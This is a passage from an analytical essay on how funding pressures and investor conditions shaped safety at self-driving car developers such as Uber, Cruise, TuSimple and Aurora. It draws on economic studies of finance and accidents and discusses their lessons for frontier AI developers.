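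Starsky's case is reasonable evidence that safety work did little to help a start-up raise money, but weak evidence that safety work caused the company to fail. The skills involved were in demand, and Schlegel estimated that competitors including Waymo, Cruise and TuSimple hired about 85 percent of Starsky's engineers.

### Uber's unit before the Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group mainly had to persuade Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, rather than venture investors. The unit was costing at least $600 million a year, and Boing Boing (2018) quotes a New York Times report that Khosrowshahi had considered closing it before deciding that Uber's future depended on it. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Khosrowshahi planned to visit the Arizona team in April 2018 and that Uber hoped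 to launch a driverless car service there by December.

On March 18, 2018, one of the unit's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

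The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching between labels several times. Each new label wiped the record of where she had been, so the software could not predict her path. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. It was designed to then delay braking for one second, to check for a false alarm and give the operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake firmly only if doing so could prevent the crash altogether. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

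The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the agency also blamed the unit's inadequate safety culture, and several earlier decisions had left that one operator as almost the only safeguard.

Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October the unit gave both jobs to the driver, who now used a simpler tablet. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. In the NTSB's view, the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. The unit had cameras pointed at operators but rarely checked how they behaved. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations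 handled those duties and had no experience in safety management. The unit had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other.

The NTSB did not include financial pressure among the causes. The evidence for it comes mainly from Julie Bort's November 2018 Business Insider article, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. They said that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and planned to win him over with a demonstration that staff called "Dara's ride". A bigger public demonstration was to follow at the end of the year. In November 2017 the product team set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for the public demonstration.

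Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. They restored some of the swerving within weeks, but not the hard braking. Employees also said Uber paid bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, with or without careful testing. The company replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

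The engineers wrote in their email that they gave up emergency braking for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause an accident if the operator did not take over in time and nearby drivers were not paying attention. Uber gave the NTSB a similar explanation about false alarms. This was a reasonable concern with immature software, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. One employee pointed out to Bort that gentler responses could also make the ride smoother, so the engineers may have wanted that too. The two-day gap between the documents does not show which motive mattered more.

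The combination of decisions is harder to defend. Once the unit could not rely on the software to brake hard, safety depended on an alert human, yet it had just removed one of the two people from each car. The unit could also have driven its cars more slowly. When Uber later resumed testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, it let the car brake hard and reported no increase in false alarms. But slower cars would have covered fewer miles, and the unit had to show mileage.

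Five days before the crash, Miller, then a manager in the unit's testing operation, emailed its leaders. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes the email as saying that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Smart Cities Dive reports that Miller also believed Uber could have cut its test fleet by as much as 85 percent and still collected the safety data it needed. If that was right, much of the driving exposed the public to risk mainly to make the programme look busy. Uber partly conceded this after the crash, acknowledging that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

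Some of the unit's conduct does not fit this account. It asked the research organisation RAND in 2017 to help develop safety measures, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018), and it stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that November. Some of Bort's sources blamed poor communication between teams more than any wish to impress the chief executive. The sources were also anonymous, and people who dislike their managers may remember events as worse than they were.

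The link between Uber's wish for more test vehicles and its removal of the second operator has the best support, because Uber described it to investigators. It is only plausible that fear of cancellation influenced the braking design. It is also unclear how real the threat of cancellation was by early 2018, if Khosrowshahi had already decided to keep the unit. Staff may not have known that, and they would have acted on the risk to funding that they believed they faced.

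### SoftBank's conditional investment in Cruise

Unlike in the Uber case, a written condition applied to more than a billion dollars of Cruise's funding. In May 2018 the Vision Fund, a technology fund run by the Japanese company SoftBank, agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise for 19.6 percent of the company. According to General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, the fund would pay $900 million at closing and $1.35 billion once Cruise's vehicles were "ready for commercial deployment", subject to regulatory approval. Fortune (2018) reported that GM and SoftBank also agreed to wait seven years before either could seek to cash out. The deal therefore combined a long commitment with a large reward for launching.

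The earlier model gives a rough estimate of that reward. With ρ at 10 percent, postponing a payment of $1.35 billion by a year costs the recipient nearly $130 million. Cruise would have lost less by waiting, because the fund would get shares in exchange for the money.

The effect on safety also depends on how the contract defined the condition. GM's announcement referred to vehicles that were ready, but Weil, the law firm that advised SoftBank, described the payment as due when Cruise achieved commercial deployment. A developer could meet the first condition without launching, but not the second. A readiness condition could therefore reward safety work if someone independent decided what counted as ready.

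Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. Fortune (2022) treated this as meeting the condition, but Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* said the following month that Cruise had yet to deploy vehicles in a ride-sharing business. The rides were still free, which may explain the disagreement. The fund never made the second payment. On March 18, 2022, GM (2022) announced that it was buying the fund's stake for $2.1 billion and investing the $1.35 billion itself.

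There is little sign that the tranche led Cruise to rush its launch. Cruise originally planned to start a service in 2019, according to Fortune (2018), but let the date slip by about three years while the money was on offer. It probably had enough funding to wait. The European Rubber Journal reported that GM told investors in 2018 it was on a path to fund Cruise fully and had not been looking for a partner.

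The tranche also cannot have directly caused Cruise's serious crash of October 2023, because the buyout had removed the condition 18 months earlier. Any pressure on Cruise to expand in those months came from other sources. A similar condition might have influenced a start-up like Starsky far more, because a much smaller sum decided whether it survived.

The deal better illustrates who gains from a launch and who bears the later losses. The Vision Fund received $2.1 billion for a $900 million investment after less than four years, a return of roughly 25 percent a year. It left before anyone could know how safely Cruise would operate a large fleet, and GM bore the losses that followed. The seven-year commitment did not prevent this exit because the two sides could agree to end it at any time.

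### Conditions that could reward safety

An investor that wanted to reward safety would struggle to tie a tranche to a self-driving car developer's accident record, because fatal accidents are too rare. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles of driving, so the developer would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles do no worse. Minor crashes would provide data much sooner, but paying for a low count would give the developer a reason not to report them. A frontier AI developer would probably find such a condition even harder to use, because AI has no standard unit of use, like the mile, for measuring an accident rate.

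A more promising condition for releasing money is that an independent reviewer has accepted the developer's safety case. The investor and the developer could choose the reviewer and the standard when they sign the deal. The developer would submit its safety case before launch, and the reviewer would check whether the evidence supported the argument. If the reviewer found gaps, the developer would get a list of them and enough money to keep working. This arrangement would give the investor some evidence of the work that Seltz-Axmacher called invisible, and the developer could earn the tranche before launching.

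This would still have the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because a safety case is a document and a developer could put its effort into the document instead of the product. A reviewer who also runs tests, reads incident records and talks to engineers would be harder to satisfy that way than one who only reads the document.

The reviewer would also need protection from pressure by everyone who wants the money released. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines someone who must decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads while working for a head of engineering who gets a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time. Koopman warns against expecting people to act routinely against their own interests, however good their intentions. A tranche could create the same conflict across a whole company, and the investor might be just as keen on an early launch. It would help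 to pay the reviewer a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and to let an outsider choose the reviewer. The joint insurer that Trout proposes would be a natural candidate to make that choice, because it would have to pay for accidents.

Investors also have simpler options. They could pay on fixed dates, the closest equivalent of Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage, but they would then give up the right to stop funding a hopeless project. As a compromise, they could keep the milestones but extend the deadline automatically whenever the developer finds and documents a safety problem. Developers might abuse such a clause, so it would probably need a reviewer as well. Part of an early investor's profit could also be held back for a few years after launch, which in Cruise's case would have left the Vision Fund with something to lose in 2023.

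None of the three companies had funding that depended on an independently reviewed safety case. There appears to be no well-known example elsewhere, but investment contracts are usually confidential, so some may contain such a term. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI did carry a condition, but it concerned OpenAI's legal structure.

Many frontier AI developers already publish frontier safety policies that investors could build on. An investor could withhold a tranche until a reviewer confirmed that the developer had followed its policy. The developer might respond by weakening the policy, so the deal would have to set the policy's minimum content in advance.

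## Safety when funding is scarce and when it is plentiful

A backer who attaches no conditions still affects safety through how much money it provides. More money might make a developer safer, since testing and maintenance cost money. Studies of other industries partly support this, but some find more accidents when business is good. None of them covers AI developers, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

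### Injuries at companies short of cash

Some of the best evidence comes from workplace injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. They studied injuries because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets, its workplaces tended to have 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Past debt predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

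A badly run company might still borrow too much and neglect its machines, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table scales each result to a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of assets.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those whose owners could bring foreign profits home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% lower | Assumes owners could use all their recent foreign profits |
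| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those whose owners had large debts falling due | 11.9% higher | The two groups of workplaces already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% lower when oil income rose | Only 19 companies |

No single result is conclusive, but it is hard to think of another cause that would produce all three. The likely mechanism is that a company can postpone maintenance and training, usually without immediate harm. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees, on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

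These cuts probably hurt the owners too. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each extra injury costs a company $99,000, partly because workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. A company short of cash may therefore cut even the safety work that would have paid for itself.

Lenders can also pressure companies to cut costs. When a borrower breaks a covenant (a condition of its loan, such as a limit on total debt), the lender gains the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that this pressure makes workplaces more dangerous. An investor who can withhold a tranche of funding has similar power over an AI developer, and using it to demand savings might have a similar effect.

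### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have much stronger reasons to avoid accidents than most companies, because a crash is public and passengers can switch to a rival. Even so, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) found that higher profits were followed by fewer accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year, or roughly 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it probably doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

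The smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Among them, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear pattern. Accidents were too rare to establish that the two groups differed, but the difference was clear in reports of lesser incidents from 1981 to 1986. Those reports are less reliable because a careful airline may report more incidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely. The data could not distinguish a shortage of cash from other explanations, such as limited liability.

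Later research complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goals. Each 10 percent deviation from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. This suggests that a shortage of cash isn't the only factor, since the airlines furthest below their goals would then have been the most dangerous. Managers may be most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would be enough to reach the goal.

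### Companies that narrowly meet a forecast

Listed companies face a similar temptation every quarter, when shareholders compare their earnings with analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, using 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at 5 to 15 percent.

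The researchers' own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), offers two explanations. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more, presumably by working faster or longer. The link between earnings expectations and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

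Stein's model predicts this behaviour, since shareholders can't easily see what a company spends on training. The study doesn't prove that forecasts cause injuries, because companies that narrowly meet them may differ in other ways. A company can care about meeting a forecast even when it has plenty of cash, so the same pressure could affect a rich AI developer after it lists its shares.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on calls with investors. This is compatible with the finding about forecasts, because analysts could discourage neglect in general while their forecasts encourage it in particular quarters. The overall effect of public listing seems worse in coal mining. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry find that mine safety deteriorates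 sharply under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rises most.

### Accidents when business is good

A boom in demand gives a company more money for safety but also makes safety more expensive, because a company that can sell everything it makes loses more whenever it stops work for training or repairs. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by studying American metal mines, whose owners have no control over world metal prices.

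When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 percent in the next quarter. Government inspectors also found about 1.3 percent more safety violations. New recruits account for part of the increase in injuries, but injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Severe injuries rose too, so workers were not simply reporting more minor ones.

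Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owner also had a mine producing a different metal. When the other metal's price rose, the owner had more cash for both mines, but stopping work at the first mine cost no more than before. Injuries at the first mine fell. Extra cash made mines safer, but when it came from a higher price for the mine's own metal, the incentive to produce more outweighed this effect.

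This suggests that the source of the money matters for AI developers. An investment that arrives while a developer has few customers resembles cash from the other mine. Money from a sudden rush of customers resembles a higher metal price, because every week of extra testing now delays more sales. The comparison is imperfect, since a mine's danger comes largely from physical work. Software doesn't become more dangerous just because its engineers are busy, though they may well review it less carefully.

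### Two studies of private equity

A private equity fund buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of listed American companies that funds bought between 1997 and 2007 with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent from the four years before the buyout to the four years after, although they should have risen if debt causes injuries. Inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the companies were not merely hiding injuries.

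The debt may still have done some harm, because injuries fell less where the fund had borrowed more. But other changes outweighed it. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more detailed data on operations and accepted lower profits at first. One former private equity executive recalled that funds sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years, which the executive thought listed companies could not do. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often. This fits the idea that leaving the stock market relieved short-term pressure, though the evidence is indirect.

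Nursing homes fared much worse. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American homes that private equity funds bought between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that going to such a home raised a short-stay patient's chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11 percent. A simple comparison showed deaths rising by only about 2 percent, partly because the homes had also begun admitting healthier patients. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home. Patients usually choose a home nearby, but distance should have little to do with how ill they are.

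After the buyouts, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. Interest payments rose by more than 200 percent. The homes hired more registered nurses, and their sickest patients seem to have fared no worse, so the extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. The funds did not choose homes at random, so the effect might differ in homes they did not buy.

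Whether the owner pays for the harm probably explains much of the difference between the studies. A worker's injury stops production, raises insurance premiums and may lead to a lawsuit. A nursing home gets about three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and its patients may be too ill to compare homes or move to a better one. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell most in homes that relied heavily on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and in those with more debt.

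The companies also differed in ownership before the buyouts. Cohn and colleagues found the improvement at companies that had been publicly listed, and no change in a small sample of private ones. A buyout could not free an already private nursing home from quarterly forecasts, but it still added debt. Cohn and colleagues also measured harm to workers, while the nursing home study measured harm to patients. A buyout could make a nursing home safer for its staff and more dangerous for its patients, and neither study would have detected both effects.

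If this carries over to AI, it supports Trout's distinction between customers and outsiders. A patient new owner would do more to protect customers than outsiders, because the outsiders' position is closer to that of the nursing home patients.

### What a funding boom does

A boom changes which developers exist as well as how much money each has. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. It compared those first funded in quarters when investors backed many new companies with those first funded in quieter quarters. Moving from a quarter at the 25th percentile of funding activity to one at the 75th raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20 to 35 percent. But among start-ups that reached the stock market, the same move added about $54 million to the company's value on the day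 it listed. Listed start-ups from busy quarters also produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

The pattern suggests that investors funded riskier and more novel companies during booms. If they had merely funded worse ones, the survivors should have been worth less. The same investors changed their behaviour over the cycle, and only the more experienced ones found clearly bigger successes in booms.

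To test whether plentiful money encouraged riskier choices or new inventions attracted the money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established businesses, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and endowments often treat buyout and venture funds as one kind of investment, so money tends to reach both together. The pattern remained, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors take more risk.

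The study measured financial risk, but a start-up can be at risk of bankruptcy without endangering the public, and vice versa. Still, a boom probably funds more developers whose technology nobody understands well, and it may leave more of them short of cash later. Suppose investors fund 100 start-ups in a quiet period and 200 in a boom. At the failure rates above, 20 of the first group and 70 of the second would go bankrupt. Most of those 70 would presumably be short of money in their last months, and the evidence from factories suggests that safety suffers under those conditions.

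Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also argue that investors who expect funding to become scarce avoid the most novel start-ups, and that some technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years. Ending booms would therefore prevent some useful inventions as well as reckless ones. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, add that a boom can change the terms of funding. This could affect safety if investors competing for a deal drop conditions they would otherwise demand.

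### Why dearer capital can make a harmful company worse

Some investors hope to restrain a dangerous developer by refusing to fund it. Others have tried this with polluters, and *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) suggests it may backfire. Hartzmark and Shue ranked companies by greenhouse gas emissions relative to output and examined how those emissions changed when each company's cost of capital, the return its investors demand, rose or fell. Companies with low emissions barely changed, but the heaviest polluters became dirtier when their cost of capital rose. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, a rise of one percentage point was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales.

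Hartzmark and Shue contrast the insurer Travelers with Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier that emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue. Travelers has little pollution left to cut, however cheaply it can borrow. Martin Marietta had paid for cleaner ways of making cement, but it could go back to the old ones if it had to worry about its short-term survival. That would add about a million tons of emissions, roughly 30 times what Travelers emits in a year.

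This is because clean production usually costs money now and pays off later. In an invented example, a company can either keep a dirty process that brings in $11 million after one year or build a clean one that brings in $14 million after four. If investors demand a 5 percent annual return, the dirty process is worth $10.5 million today and the clean one $11.5 million. If they demand 15 percent, the dirty process is worth more, at $9.6 million against $8.0 million, so the company keeps it.

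This reasoning also applies to a developer that is short of cash but can still operate. Its safety research is like the clean process, and releasing its existing model is like the dirty one. Investors who raise the developer's cost of capital without stopping its work could well make it less careful.

The argument is much weaker for a developer with no revenue. Martin Marietta can keep selling cement if investors leave, but a start-up with nothing to sell has to close. More expensive capital may also make a developer smaller. Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions relative to output, so a company could become dirtier by their measure but pollute less in total because it produced less. Similarly, a poorer AI developer might test each model less carefully but train fewer and weaker ones. Whether the public would be safer depends on which of these effects is larger, and there seems to be no data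 on that for AI.

The reasoning also assumes that the cleaner choice eventually pays, so cheap capital, like patience, does nothing about harm that falls only on others.

In principle, investors could avoid the problem by offering cheaper capital to polluters that improve. But Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds mostly rewarded trivial reductions in emissions by companies that were already clean. An investor who wanted safer AI could make the same mistake by backing only developers whose products could never do much harm.

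### TuSimple

TuSimple, a developer of driverless trucks, shows that plenty of money does not guarantee caution. It listed its shares in April 2021, raising about $1.1 billion for itself at a valuation of about $8.5 billion. It had told investors it would run a truck with nobody on board by the end of the year, and it did so on December 22, over about 80 miles of road in Arizona.

On April 6, 2022, a TuSimple truck with two people on board suddenly turned left on a highway in Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was seriously hurt. The crash became widely known only in August, when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. According to an internal company report that the newspaper obtained, the people in the cab had not properly restarted the driving system before switching it on. The system then carried out a command to turn left that was about two and a half minutes old.

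TuSimple blamed human error. Outside researchers told the newspaper that this explanation was inadequate, because a well-designed system would have discarded such an old command whatever the people in the cab had done. Their criticism seems right, since a truck lacks a basic safeguard if missing a step in a restart can make it turn sharply at highway speed.

Two federal road safety agencies looked into the crash, but neither appears to have published a reconstruction like the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, so the technical explanation comes mainly from the company. There is no public finding that investor pressure caused the crash.

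That claim rests on the accounts of former staff, more than a dozen of whom told the Wall Street Journal that TuSimple was risking safety in its rush to bring driverless trucks to market. A former safety employee had also sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns. TuSimple disputed this. So many similar accounts deserve some weight, but people who have left a company may have grievances, and the former staff described a general atmosphere rather than the cause of this crash. In 2024 TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who alleged among other things that it had misled them about safety. It did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

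TuSimple showed some caution afterwards. It said it had stopped its whole fleet, ordered an independent review and changed its systems to prevent a repeat. But it did little to publicise the crash before the newspaper reported it.

TuSimple left American trucking for several reasons, and the crash was probably not the main one. In October 2022 its board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, after an internal inquiry into dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up founded by another of TuSimple's founders. The inquiry found that employees had worked for Hydron on TuSimple's time and shared confidential information with it. These findings concerned trade secrets and management, not safety. Hou denied wrongdoing. The truck maker Navistar then ended its partnership with TuSimple. TuSimple cut its staff repeatedly and closed its American operations in December 2023.

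It had more than $1 billion at the time of the crash, so it could easily have paid for more testing, and it still had several hundred million dollars when it left. If the former staff were right, it lacked time because it had promised shareholders quick progress. But a rich and patient company could also have overlooked the same software fault, and one crash isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is correct.

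### Developers with ample cash

The findings on debt, loan covenants and more expensive capital depend on a company having less money than it could usefully spend. Rose's results for small airlines probably do too. They are a reasonable guide to a start-up that is running out of cash, or to a developer whose main backer has just left. But they provide little evidence about a developer that can easily raise billions of dollars, and they don't show that giving such a developer more money would make it safer.

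For a rich developer, the remaining dangers come from having a lot to sell, as at the mines, or a target to meet, as at the listed companies. The nursing home results depend partly on debt, but an owner with no debt could still neglect people if their suffering cost it no money.

A company with plenty of cash may still be short of something else that safety work needs. Safety practitioners told Cohn and Wardlaw that budget limits, at individual workplaces as well as whole companies, were an important obstacle to their work. At a frontier AI developer, the scarce resource may be computing power, which safety researchers have to share with paying customers and with colleagues training the next model. An investor who wanted to support safety might achieve more by having the developer reserve some computing power for it than by investing another billion dollars.

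## What a buyer takes over when a development unit is sold

A backer that loses patience with a developer may sell it instead of cutting its budget. The buyer then decides how much safety work continues, but some of what made the developer safe may not transfer in the sale.

A contract can transfer property and legal obligations, but not employees, who are free to refuse the new job, or the way they made decisions together.

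| What might move | Does a contract move it? | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and patents | Yes | Engineers who understand them |
| Staff | No, though it can offer them jobs and pay them to stay | Their agreement |
| Written safety procedures | Yes, and anyone can copy a published one | Managers who enforce them |
| Permits | Sometimes | A regulator's approval, and perhaps a new application |
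| Past liabilities | Depends on the form of the deal | Enough money to pay them |
| Habits of decision | No | The people who had them, with the same authority as before |

If the buyer acquires the company itself, by merger or by buying its shares, the company's debts and lawsuits come with it. If the buyer takes only chosen assets, American courts usually leave the liabilities with the seller. They make exceptions, for instance when the buyer is really the old company under a new name.

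Uber's driverless unit shows how much a unit's practice can differ from its written procedures. Before the Tempe crash, the unit banned its test operators from using phones. The NTSB found that the unit caught 18 operators breaking the ban between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. But it usually checked its camera recordings only after someone had reported a possible offence. It also had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator in the crash, either before or after it. A buyer who read these policies in early 2018 would have learned little about how the unit supervised its operators.

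### Uber's reforms after the Tempe crash

The unit stopped testing on public roads on March 19, 2018, the day after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and resumed nine months later. It then tested only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from 45 before the crash. It was still restricted to that loop when the NTSB reported in November 2019.

The engineers moved Uber's radar to another frequency so that it no longer interfered with the Volvo's, and switched the Volvo's emergency braking back on. They also removed the one-second delay before braking and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software now allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept the record of an object's movements when the object's classification changed. In the unit's own simulation of the crash, the new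 software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but engineers can usually prevent a specific accident when they already know its details.

The unit put a second person back in each car. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to the supervisor. Any employee could ask the unit to suspend testing over a safety concern. A new safety department took over operator training and operational safety, making this work independent of the teams developing and testing the cars.

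The department also began building a safety management system, a method common in aviation for finding risks across a whole company, deciding who will deal with each one and checking that the remedy works. In 2019 the unit expected the work to take until 2024. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, and formally recommended that Uber complete the system. Uber sold the unit long before 2024, leaving the buyer to finish the system.

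Nat Beuse led the unit's safety team. Beuse had overseen vehicle safety research at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that sets vehicle standards. Before the sale, the unit published a safety case framework, which lists the claims a developer must support before its cars drive without a human, but not necessarily the evidence for them.

Uber and its partners paid for all this while the unit was doing little driving. Some investors were still willing to back the unit after the crash, as SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso bought about 14 percent of it for $1 billion in 2019.

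### The sale to Aurora

Aurora was a start-up whose founders had worked on driverless cars at Google, Tesla and Uber. In December 2020 it agreed to take over Uber's driverless-car unit, and it paid in its own shares. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Uber would also invest $400 million in Aurora and hold about 26 percent of it. Uber, the unit's other investors and the employees who stayed would together hold about 40 percent. The shares Aurora issued for the unit were worth about $1.9 billion when the deal closed in January 2021. Reports in December had put the price at $4 billion, and investors had valued the unit at $7.25 billion in 2019.

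Cost seems to have driven the sale more than safety did. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. For months, SoftBank, the venture fund Benchmark and other investors in Uber had privately pressed its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to reconsider the project. Uber's $400 million would have covered less than ten months of the unit's old spending, so Aurora soon needed more. It raised about $1.1 billion after costs when it listed its shares in November 2021. The unit no longer had an impatient owner in Uber, but Aurora now had launch dates to meet, having told investors to expect driverless trucks in late 2023 and a ride-hailing service in late 2024.

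After the sale, Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board. Some of the unit's staff had feared before the Tempe crash that he would cancel the project, but as one of several directors he could no longer do so alone.

#### Staff and contracts

The unit had about 1,200 employees and Aurora about 600. To encourage the unit's staff to stay, the deal let them keep earning, for one year, Uber shares they had already been promised, as long as they worked at Aurora. This cost about $140 million, or roughly $117,000 a person if everyone had qualified. By September 2021 Aurora employed about 1,600 people, 200 fewer than the combined total before the deal, even though it had been hiring. Aurora let some people go, recording nearly $16 million in severance costs. Others left for better options, including Raquel Urtasun, the unit's chief scientist, who founded a competitor, Waabi, in 2021.

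Even a contract may not transfer automatically to the buyer. The unit had one paying customer, and the sale led to that customer's contract being cancelled and renegotiated.

Aurora took over the unit by merger, which would normally bring its liabilities too, but the most obvious one, for the crash that killed Herzberg, was no longer outstanding. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

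#### Safety leadership and the framework

Beuse moved to Aurora as vice president of safety and became its chief safety officer in 2023. Beuse's testimony to Congress, *The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles* (2022), described a safety management system with a review board for risk decisions and a way for any employee to report a concern. Aurora's chief executive was personally accountable for the safety of operations.

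Aurora had also published a safety case framework in August 2021, seven months after the deal closed. Its main claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests on five principles: the vehicle must be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Uber's unit had used the same five words in its own safety report in 2018. Beuse did not tell Congress that the framework came from Uber, but the shared wording is hard to explain otherwise. He said that Aurora was the only company "currently operating" in the industry to have shared such a framework, which would be accurate even if Uber's unit had shared one first.

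The five headings and Beuse's statement are weaker evidence of continuity, because headings are easy to copy and he was speaking as an Aurora executive. Beuse's move to Aurora is better evidence, because as the unit's safety chief he knew why it had adopted its rules and was senior enough to defend them. His move still doesn't show how often Aurora's managers accepted his advice when it was expensive.

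In an interview that Aurora (2021) published that June, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt discussed the agency's decision to close its recommendation to Uber's unit with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which only five other highway recommendations had earned since 2010. He credited the unit with learning from its mistakes and promoting safety management systems to the rest of the industry. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as April 2024, but the agency must have first given the rating by the time of the 2021 interview. If the earlier date is right, the agency was judging work done mostly under Uber, about three years before the unit had expected to finish, so the rating supports Uber's reforms more than Aurora's handling of them.

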